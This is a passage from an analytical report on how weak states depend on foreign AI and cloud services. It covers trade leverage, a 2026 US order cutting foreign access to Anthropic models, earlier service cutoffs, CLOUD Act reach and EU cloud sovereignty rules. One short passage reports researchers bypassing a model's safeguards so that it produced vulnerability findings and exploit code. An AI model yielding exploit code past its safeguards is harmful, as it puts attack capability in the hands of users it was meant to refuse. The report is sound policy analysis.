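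Weak states may benefit from this fragmentation, even though it makes the world poorer. In the basic model, countries cannot sell their home alternatives abroad, so each one that switches to its own only shrinks the shared system. But AI models can be supplied across borders, and open-weight ones at almost no cost. If a middle power builds a good model or cloud to protect itself from Washington and then offers it to others, a weak state gains a second supplier and could become harder to coerce.

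### What limits the leverage

The harm a large power can threaten limits what it can obtain. A government that would lose 3 percent of its national income by refusing a demand should not comply if complying would cost it 5 percent. A threat to cut off access to a chatbot is therefore unlikely to secure a naval base. But a government gives up very little by voting with a large power on a resolution that few people at home care about, so even a mild threat might be enough to secure its vote.

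Cutting off a customer also costs the supplier revenue, which protects large customers far more than small ones. The biggest American technology companies need the world's business to pay for their data centres, so a government that ordered them out of the European Union would hurt them badly. The revenue from a Pacific island's ministries is too small to discourage a cutoff. Clayton and colleagues assume that punishing a single firm costs the hegemon nothing because one firm is tiny compared with the whole market, and much the same is true of a very small state.

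Other customers' reactions may protect a small country that depends on a producer state. If the producer cut it off over a minor quarrel, dozens of governments would wonder whether they were next, and some would start looking for another supplier. A threat to cut off supply is therefore less credible when the demand is petty and the punishment would be public. This protection works only if the leaders making the threat care about the loss of trust, which takes years to do damage.

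The credibility of threats is hard to study because a threat doesn't have to be carried out if the target gives in. A list of actual cut-offs therefore leaves out the cases in which leverage worked best.

Targets can also adapt. After Western countries sanctioned Russia in 2014 for seizing Crimea, it expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to analyse what companies told investors, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American controls on chip exports by doing more of their own research. But Russia and China have large economies and many engineers, and Russia had eight years to prepare. A weak state has the best chance of adapting if it starts before it comes under pressure, for instance by keeping a second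 contract or a backup that its staff know how to use.

In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay criticising his own early work, Hirschman pointed to another advantage of the weaker side. The relationship matters far more to the dependent country than to the dominant one, so the dependent country is likely to work harder to escape than the dominant one will to prevent it. This is plausible for AI. Perhaps a few officials in Washington think about Fiji's cloud contracts, while a Fijian minister could make them a priority for years.

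A government can resist only pressure it has noticed. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models a state that works on another country's citizens and companies so that they push their own government towards the policy it wants. The target government passes the pressure along until it detects the scheme, then pushes back. The US Army's research office funded the work, which is meant to help design such schemes. The results come from simulations, so they do not show how often such schemes occur or succeed. But a foreign AI supplier could apply this kind of pressure through the local firms that rely on it, because those firms would ask their government to settle any dispute quickly.

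Finally, the countries that supply American AI companies with chips, memory and refined minerals could hurt the United States by withholding them, which gives Washington a reason to be careful with those countries. Weak states rarely have such a product, and having one may not give them enough leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sells its copper and cobalt mainly to China and buys many of its mining supplies there. A break between them would hurt the Congo badly and China hardly at all.

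### Power between pairs of countries

That comparison comes from *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026), which tries to measure what Hirschman described. It uses a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies and 50 industries. For each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, it calculates what would happen in the short run if the two stopped trading. Buyers look for the same input among their other suppliers but fail to replace 30 percent of the displaced trade, and the shortages spread from one producer to the next. The country that loses the smaller fraction of its economic activity is the more powerful.

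In the median pair, one country loses a fraction more than four times as large as the other's. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 others, and China is the stronger side against all but the United States.

| Pair | Loss to the weaker side | Loss to the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and China | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Mexico and the United States | 10.9% | 0.6% |
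| Canada and the United States | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Taiwan and China | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| China and the United States | 1.4% | 0.6% |

This power depends mostly on the size of the two economies. The bigger economy is the stronger side in 94 percent of pairs, because the same lost dollar is a smaller part of it. Which country runs the trade deficit makes almost no difference. But when the bigger economy is no more than twice the size of the smaller one, the smaller one is stronger 23 percent of the time. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, yet Korea would lose more from a break in trade because its factories need the fuel and ores it buys from Australia. Selling something essential can make up for a moderate difference in size, but not for the gap between a small country and the United States.

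The size of a country's loss from a break with a trading partner matters more for its sovereignty than how that loss compares with the partner's. A country that would lose a hundred times as much as its partner can still refuse the partner's demands if its own loss is a tenth of one percent of economic activity. Most of the losses are small. Even Vietnam, one of the most exposed economies, would lose only about half a percent on average across its trading partners. The danger comes from one or two relationships. The 25 most exposed economies would each lose between 4.7 and 14.2 percent of economic activity in a break with the partner they can least afford to lose. Belarus, which depends on Russia, would lose the most.

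Bhattathiripad and Veetil then compared their measure with history. They collected 36 cases between 1998 and 2022 in which one country began restricting trade with another, and the stronger country started the restrictions in 32 of them. In a larger database of sanctions, the stronger side started 170 of 185 episodes.

This is a good match, but the test was easy. The United States and China started 17 of the 36 cases, and they are stronger than nearly everyone, so those cases could hardly have come out differently. The other countries provide better evidence, since they were the stronger side in 16 of their 19 decisions. The test also covers only who starts sanctions, not whether the targets gave in, and the weaker side of a dispute can still hold out. The weaker side carried out six of the nine recorded retaliations.

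The study measures trade in general, so AI would barely show up in it. A government's subscription to a foreign model is counted in the total for a whole industry, and the table covers 2022, when few governments used such models. A country could look safe by this measure even if its tax office would stop working when an American company closed its account.

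## Losing access to foreign AI and digital services

Suppliers sometimes cut customers off, either on a government's orders or by their own choice. The clearest case in AI began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. That order applied worldwide, so earlier cases involving office software and satellite internet are better evidence of what happens when a single customer is cut off.

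### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days before. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable, which blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos blocked much less and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under this letter, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model.

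According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were weak. Customers abroad use a closed model remotely and never receive a copy, and the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote use under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn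 the order, but the department lifted it after 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits are decided.

The order led to a worldwide shutdown because it applied to foreigners wherever they were, including inside the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Kenyan student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, as well as customers abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, though its older models kept working.

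On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to more partners, including foreign ones. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the restrictions listed Anthropic's promises, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

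### The dispute over security

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls only after the company refused.

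Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the exploit as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tried it on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government may have had evidence it did not publish. But the claim is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it against models already on sale. If the claim is right, foreigners could still get the reportedly dangerous capability from other models after the ban on Fable. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger, since Anthropic itself says it can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The order also treated Canada the same as Russia, which neither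 argument explains.

Other explanations circulated. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, as well as Anthropic's long quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

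Whatever the motive, Washington had asked nothing of the foreign customers who lost access, so they could not have avoided the shutdown by behaving differently. The order is strong evidence that the United States can cut off foreign access in an evening, but not that it was trying to coerce anyone abroad.

### What customers abroad lost

The loudest complaints came from rich countries. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) quotes Emmanuel Macron calling the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Macron warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI. The EU had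 a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days.

Accounts from poorer countries come mostly from software developers, not governments. In the blog post *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), an engineer in Cape Town describes using Fable to trace errors in a company's purchasing data from the original reports to the final dashboard. Opus, an older Anthropic model, had struggled to keep track of the whole problem. The engineer had also started using Fable to check work by a competing OpenAI tool. On 13 June the engineer lost access to Fable, despite paying the same subscription price as Americans.

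But the engineer still had Opus 4.8. It worked for about seventy minutes on a realistic simulation of an hourglass, a test that no earlier model had passed, and the engineer estimated that it got roughly 98 percent of the way. The engineer's software could in principle switch between AI suppliers, but the work needed to make switching easy was unfinished. Users in the United Arab Emirates had also lost the newest models and kept the older ones, according to tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide*.

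These losses are real but small. Fable had been on sale for three days, too short a time for any tax office or hospital to come to depend on it. Most weak states lost even less when Mythos became unavailable, because they had never had access to it. An order covering every Anthropic model after ministries had used them for five years would cause larger losses, and the legal reasoning in the June letter could support such an order.

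### A court, a refinery and an army

Three earlier cases each involved a single customer. One was the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes. Another was Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest refineries and is part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The third was Ukraine's army, which relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

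| Case | Who decided | Legal basis | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | The US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut to Americans | US export controls | Hours |
| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions on the prosecutor | Within about three months of the sanctions |
| Nayara's Microsoft services, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions, which may not have required it | Four days after the sanctions |
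| Starlink in southern Ukraine, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes this | None known | At once |

President Trump sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people listed. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court, but it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It is still disputed whether Microsoft or the court's staff closed the account, and how much choice the court had.

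In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The court has only about 1,800 workstations, roughly as many as a ministry in a small country, so a weak state could plausibly do the same. But new software could not protect the court's officials from the other effects of sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lives and works in Europe, where no American court has authority over him. After Washington sanctioned him in August 2025, he told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that European banks had turned him away too.

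On 18 July 2025, the EU added Nayara to its sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Four days later, Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams messaging service. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It moved to an Indian email provider and took the case to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, before the court ruled.

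EU sanctions bind companies and people in the EU, and business done there. Microsoft is American and Nayara's dealings were in India, but Microsoft has large European subsidiaries that could have faced penalties. Nobody outside the company knows whether its lawyers believed they had to cut Nayara off or were only being careful. Suppliers have good reason to be too careful, since breaking sanctions can cost them far more than losing one customer. Sanctions can therefore cut off customers whom the law may not cover.

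Nayara also had advantages that few customers in weak states would have. It supplies a significant share of India's fuel, and Microsoft earns a great deal in India and has thousands of staff there, so an Indian judge could have put serious pressure on the company. A judge in Fiji would have far less leverage over a supplier with little or no staff or property there.

Ukraine had fewer alternatives than the court or the refinery. SpaceX sent the first Starlink terminals within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the army came to use them to communicate and to direct drones and artillery. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Russian-held Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this to say that coverage had not been on. Musk said he did not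 want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later said that American sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without government approval.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious allegation, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around the end of September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, soldiers lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. If Reuters is right, a private citizen of another country changed the course of a battle, and Ukraine could only ask him to reconsider.

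These three cases involved ordinary software and communications, not AI models, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of losing AI. The ICC and Nayara could move to other email services, and both knew how to run an office without Microsoft. An agency that had come to depend on AI would probably find it harder to recover.

### Sorting countries into tiers

The June order shut out close allies along with other countries. An earlier American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have given countries different levels of access. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days in office. The framework controlled exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items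 and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls the framework's national chip quotas unprecedented.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close allies, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Mostly free of licences |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Fiji and Kenya | A national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced processors through 2027, with small orders exempt |
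| Bottom | Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia, Haiti and Somalia | Almost none |

A middle-tier country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security. Better access therefore depended partly on the country's own policy toward third countries. A government might well have agreed with the American position anyway, but one that needed the chips and had nowhere else to buy them would have found the agreement hard to refuse.

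The cap would have had little effect on most weak states. Fifty thousand advanced processors cost well over a billion dollars, and a country like Fiji would not have bought that many. Wealthy countries with large plans, such as Saudi Arabia, had more reason to object. The bottom tier was much harsher on weak states. It included Haiti and Somalia because they were under arms embargoes, not because of fears about their AI programmes, and it would have put them under much the same restrictions as China.

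The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before its main obligations took effect. Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the underlying legal powers survived and that the Commerce Department used them in June 2026.

The tiers would have given a weak state a permanently lower rank, but a published one, so it could plan around its quota. It could also have kept using American models over the internet, because the rule controlled the weights and not their use from abroad. The June letter cut off that use and had no published criteria. The exemptions that followed favoured American organisations, and leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a scheme to give selected "trusted partners" early access. If the United States controls exports again, it may well return to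 ranking countries in some form, because shutting out everyone harms its own companies and allies.

### Rare, brief and costly

People who think this danger is exaggerated can point out that the worst cases ended quickly. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and Nayara's services for eight. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable fixed and back on sale "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

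Cutting off access also hurts the supplier, though some accounts overstate the harm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the episode taught foreign customers not to rely on American models for anything essential, and that lifting the order could not undo this. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, say that competitors took advantage. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that neither release was a coincidence.

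The order may have influenced when the developers announced their models, but training such a model takes time, so they must have started before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and Fortune (2026) attributes the models' popularity in developing countries to their balance of price and performance. The order gave customers another reason to use Chinese models, which many were already doing.

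A government on good terms with Washington may never experience a cut-off, but customers in sanctioned countries have seen several. In October 2019 the American software company Adobe told all its users in Venezuela that it would close their accounts within weeks to comply with sanctions on the country's government. Designers and students were going to lose tools they had paid for because of a dispute they had no part in. Adobe obtained a licence and reversed the decision on the day of the deadline. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, likewise writes in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that quieter and more targeted cases had already illustrated the risk before June.

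A short interruption can also do lasting harm. Nayara could manage for eight days on another email service, but the Ukrainian soldiers near Kherson reportedly missed their chance within a few hours. The June shutdown ended quickly in part because it hurt so many users at once, including American companies and the governments of Japan, Canada and Europe. A cut-off aimed only at a small island state would have brought no such pressure to restore service.

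Starlink may also provide an example of a threat that worked without being carried out. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's Starlink access while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed an agreement that April, on better terms than the first American draft. This does not prove that a threat over Starlink worked, because Ukraine also needed American weapons and intelligence and would have been under heavy pressure anyway.

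There is firmer evidence that the possibility of a cut-off changes what people do. In September 2025, when the United States was considering sanctions on the whole ICC, Reuters reported that the court had paid its staff for the rest of the year in advance and was looking for other banks and software suppliers. Any effect on its judgments would be much harder to see.

Woodward and Rogoyski give an older and far larger example. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for China to build BeiDou and for Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, to build Galileo, while Russia revived its own system, GLONASS. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

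No weak state could have afforded to build its own alternative to GPS, but many have benefited from the ones other powers built. Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS all offer free signals worldwide, so a modern phone in Fiji can usually use several systems that Fiji did not pay for. Open-weight models could give weak states a similar backup for closed models, provided those states have machines to run them on.

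## Cloud services under foreign law

The companies that sell governments a "sovereign cloud" present it as protected from foreign control. How much protection the buyer gets varies widely, because the phrase runs together four separate questions:

1. Where does the data sit?
2. Whose law binds the provider?
3. Who operates the service from day to day?
4. Who supplies the software and the chips?

Suppose the island health ministry from the earlier example moved its whole AI service from Australia to a data centre in its own capital. Australian officials could no longer order the data centre to close, and a cut cable would no longer stop the service. But if an American company owned the new data centre, an American court could still order the company to hand over patients' complaints. The company's engineers could still log in from Seattle, and the service would still depend on the company's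 software.

### How American law reaches data abroad

In 2013, American prosecutors in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). The Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

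Whether the Act covers data therefore depends on whether the company can retrieve it. A Fijian ministry's files on an American company's server in Suva are covered if the company's head office can retrieve them. Foreign companies that do enough business in the United States can also come under the Act.

The Act gives American officials less access than people often suppose, because they need a warrant to read the contents of files, and a judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. Some of these orders might help the country whose data is sought, for instance if one of its ministers had taken bribes. But the Act gives providers a specific right to object that an order conflicts with a country's law only if that country has signed an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. To contest an order for Fiji's data, a provider would have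 to rely on older, vaguer principles about respecting other countries' laws.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, has given intelligence agencies a broader power to compel American providers to turn over foreigners' communications without a separate warrant for each person. A government worried about its negotiating papers is more exposed under this power than under the CLOUD Act.

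Other countries make similar claims. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for the French company OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that French law forbade it to comply, but an Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025. A weak state could pass a law claiming the same power but would struggle to enforce it.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Asked to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's consent, he said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. Outsiders can't easily check whether one has, because American courts can forbid a provider to tell customers about an order.

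### What encryption and local operators can prevent

Encryption protects a ministry's stored files well if the ministry keeps the only key on its own premises, because the cloud company then has only scrambled text to hand over. Microsoft sells a service of this kind, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026).

AI makes it harder to keep data encrypted, because a model normally has to work on readable text. To sort a patient's complaint, the machine must first decrypt it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read it. "Confidential computing" reduces this risk by processing the data in a sealed part of the chip that the cloud company's staff cannot normally inspect. But the ministry must then trust the chip's designer, which, like the cloud company, is usually American.

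Encryption also cannot keep a service running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them. The promise has some value, but a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the June 2026 order.

A local operator gives better protection against demands for data. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Bleu, a joint venture of two other French companies, runs Microsoft's. If only French staff control access, Google should have no data to hand over in response to an American order. According to the Stanford study, Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud gives weaker legal protection. Its staff live in the EU and its systems are separate from Amazon's other clouds, but Amazon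 still owns it.

S3NS and Bleu still need updates from Google and Microsoft. If the US government stopped those updates, the French companies could keep running the software they had, but they would have to find and fix new security flaws without help from its developers. Some armed forces and spy agencies buy cloud software that runs in their own buildings with no link to the supplier. If the system really is disconnected, the supplier cannot shut it down remotely, but the buyer still needs updates.

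| Arrangement | Could an American order to the supplier yield readable data? | What could an order to stop supply do? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company owns and runs the cloud in a local data centre | Yes, unless the customer controls the keys and the provider never sees decrypted data | Stop the service at once |
| A local company runs American cloud software | Probably not | End updates and support, so the service slowly becomes unsafe |
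| The customer runs American software with no outside connection | No, if it is truly disconnected | End updates and support |
| A local company runs open-source software | No, unless that company is also under American jurisdiction | Delay new chips and replacements |

### Gaia-X and the European market

The EU has far more money, engineers and customers to devote to this problem than any weak state. Its best-known early attempt was Gaia-X, which Germany and France launched in 2019. Gaia-X was meant to write common rules and technical standards, rather than build a European rival to Amazon, so that many smaller providers could link their services and customers could move easily between them.

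Gaia-X's standards did not give European companies more servers or customers. A buyer who wanted hundreds of ready-made services from one supplier still went to Amazon or Microsoft. Gaia-X also admitted the companies it was supposed to offer an alternative to, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba. They could not sit on the board but could help write the technical rules. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving and complained that the project was reinforcing an unequal market.

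European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70 percent of it.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order against Anthropic. The act would rate cloud services for public bodies at four "assurance levels". The table summarises the main criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

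| Level | Data | Control of the provider | Operation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | Foreign owners allowed, unless their country demands early reports of security flaws | Support may come from abroad, with safeguards | Must meet current security standards |
| 2 | As level 1 | Foreign owners allowed, if safeguards stop them from reading data, disrupting service or imposing foreign sanctions | Staff in the EU | A full list of components, with audits and a replacement plan for important foreign ones |
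| 3 | As level 1 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has recognised | EU citizens in the EU | As level 2 |
| 4 | Sensitive data always stays in the EU | No foreign control | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign control over how components develop |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1, while independent auditors would check the other levels (Simmons & Simmons, *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, 2026). The level 1 rule about security flaws would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers, because Chinese rules require companies to report newly found flaws to the government within two days.

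An American-owned provider might have trouble even at level 2, which requires safeguards that prevent foreign access to customers' data. Microsoft told the French Senate that it could not guarantee this. Compliance would depend largely on whether auditors accepted customer-held encryption keys as a sufficient safeguard. The Commission could exempt a foreign country at level 3 only if that country cannot force providers to degrade or disrupt their services, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The United States would struggle to meet that condition after June 2026.

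The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips. The Commission also leaves the AI model out of its definition of a cloud service. A public body could apparently use an American model on a European-owned cloud and still meet the highest standard.

Each member state would have a year after the law took effect to identify public services that matter to public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health. It would decide whether each service needed level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data was and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. The Commission could overrule a state that chose the wrong level. An agency that had to change providers would have up to 12 months to switch.

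All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A buyer could ignore the required level only if no adequate service existed, a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would cost far too much. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would also give credit for European technology. According to Inside Global Tech, this credit would be at most 15 points out of 120, so a clearly better foreign bid could still win.

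American objections concern market access. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the position of a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the American research centre ICLE, accepts the aim of reducing dependence but argues that the top levels seek a separation from foreign law and suppliers that Europe cannot realistically have, since it needs foreign chips and frontier models. Europe does need foreign chips, but the criteria exempt them. The Commission also expects only 1 percent of public services to need level 4, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

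European critics tend to think the proposal is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), published by the think tank Open Future, predicts that it will preserve the status quo, because about 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 and level 2 would still be open to American companies. Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Airbus and fifteen other companies made a similar complaint in April 2024, when the EU dropped ownership rules from a draft security certificate for cloud services. The EU has still not adopted the certificate.

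If the 70 percent and 1 percent estimates are right, about 29 percent of public activities would fall into levels 2 and 3. The law's effect on American companies would depend mainly on how governments divided those activities between the two levels, because level 3 would normally exclude American owners and level 2 might not.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, still listed it as in progress. Parliament and the member governments must both approve it, and Jones Day gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The first risk assessments would then be due in late 2028 at the earliest.

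### Countries without Europe's market

A weak state could copy the four levels for free, and doing so would probably help its officials ask suppliers better questions. But it lacks the market that makes foreign companies want to comply. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in its European Sovereign Cloud by 2040, more than four times what Fiji's government spends in a year. If Fiji demanded a separate cloud with local owners and staff, the large suppliers would probably not bid.

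When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, services abroad became very hard to reach for about five weeks. Keeping all data at home would also be risky for a small island, because a bigger tsunami from the same eruption might have destroyed a data centre on the coast. A country in Tonga's position needs one copy of its data at home and another far away.

The European proposal could directly help a few weaker neighbours. It would let the Commission buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of several governments. Public bodies in EU candidate countries, such as Moldova and Montenegro, could join these purchases if a steering committee agreed, which would give them some of the EU's bargaining power.

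Papua New Guinea tried to keep its data at home by building a national data centre. China's Export-Import Bank lent it about US$53 million, and Huawei built the centre, which opened in 2018. Two years later the *Australian Financial Review* described an Australian-funded report for Papua New Guinea's cybersecurity agency. The report found outdated encryption, important equipment outside the firewalls, and firewalls that were already unsupported when the centre opened. It concluded that outsiders could easily intercept the data. Huawei said the project met industry standards and its customer's requirements.

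Australia was competing with China for influence in the Pacific, so it had a motive to publicise these flaws. But the government had also not set aside enough money to run the centre, and software licences had expired. The minister responsible called it a failed investment and wanted China to cancel the loan. Papua New Guinea owned the building and had its data on its own soil, but it could not afford to keep the centre working and still had the debt.

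### What the sellers offer

Suppliers still sell complete data centres to governments, now for AI. In a July 2026 study, Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported what it calls an "AI factory", often run by a local telecommunications company. They also counted 18 national projects under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that adapts OpenAI's closed models to local languages and needs. They conclude that offerings from Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies.

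An Ecuadorian company runs an Nvidia AI factory for uses such as urban safety, and moving to another company's chips could mean rewriting much of the software. American controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. OpenAI's customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying model, and the company can drop a project on its own, as it did when it shelved a large data-centre plan in Britain. Switching between these suppliers does little to reduce Washington's leverage, because they are all American.

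Nvidia answers that its customers get machines in their own country, run by a local operator, along with open-weight models and tools for building their own. OpenAI replies that most countries could not realistically build an independent model, so they should aim for good access adapted to their needs. The big cloud companies point to local operators and encryption keys that customers hold themselves.

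These answers are partly right. Meinhardt and colleagues accept that many of the offerings keep public records in the country and give local developers their first real access to AI chips. Nvidia's chips, unlike a closed model, would also keep working after a ban on new sales. The greatest risk comes from buying chips, software and models as one package, because a government that wanted to leave would have to replace all three at once.

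### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia has a different kind of protection, based on a treaty rather than market size. It keeps its land register, population records and much else only in digital form. After cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, Estonian officials wanted copies that would survive even an occupation. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a state-owned data centre there. The copies cover about ten essential databases, including the registers of people, land and businesses.

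The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was not written to cover data centres, so Estonia and Luxembourg wrote similar protections into their own agreement. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, except in an emergency such as a fire. They may not search or seize the equipment or data. A Luxembourg court therefore could not order the data centre's staff to hand over Estonia's population register.

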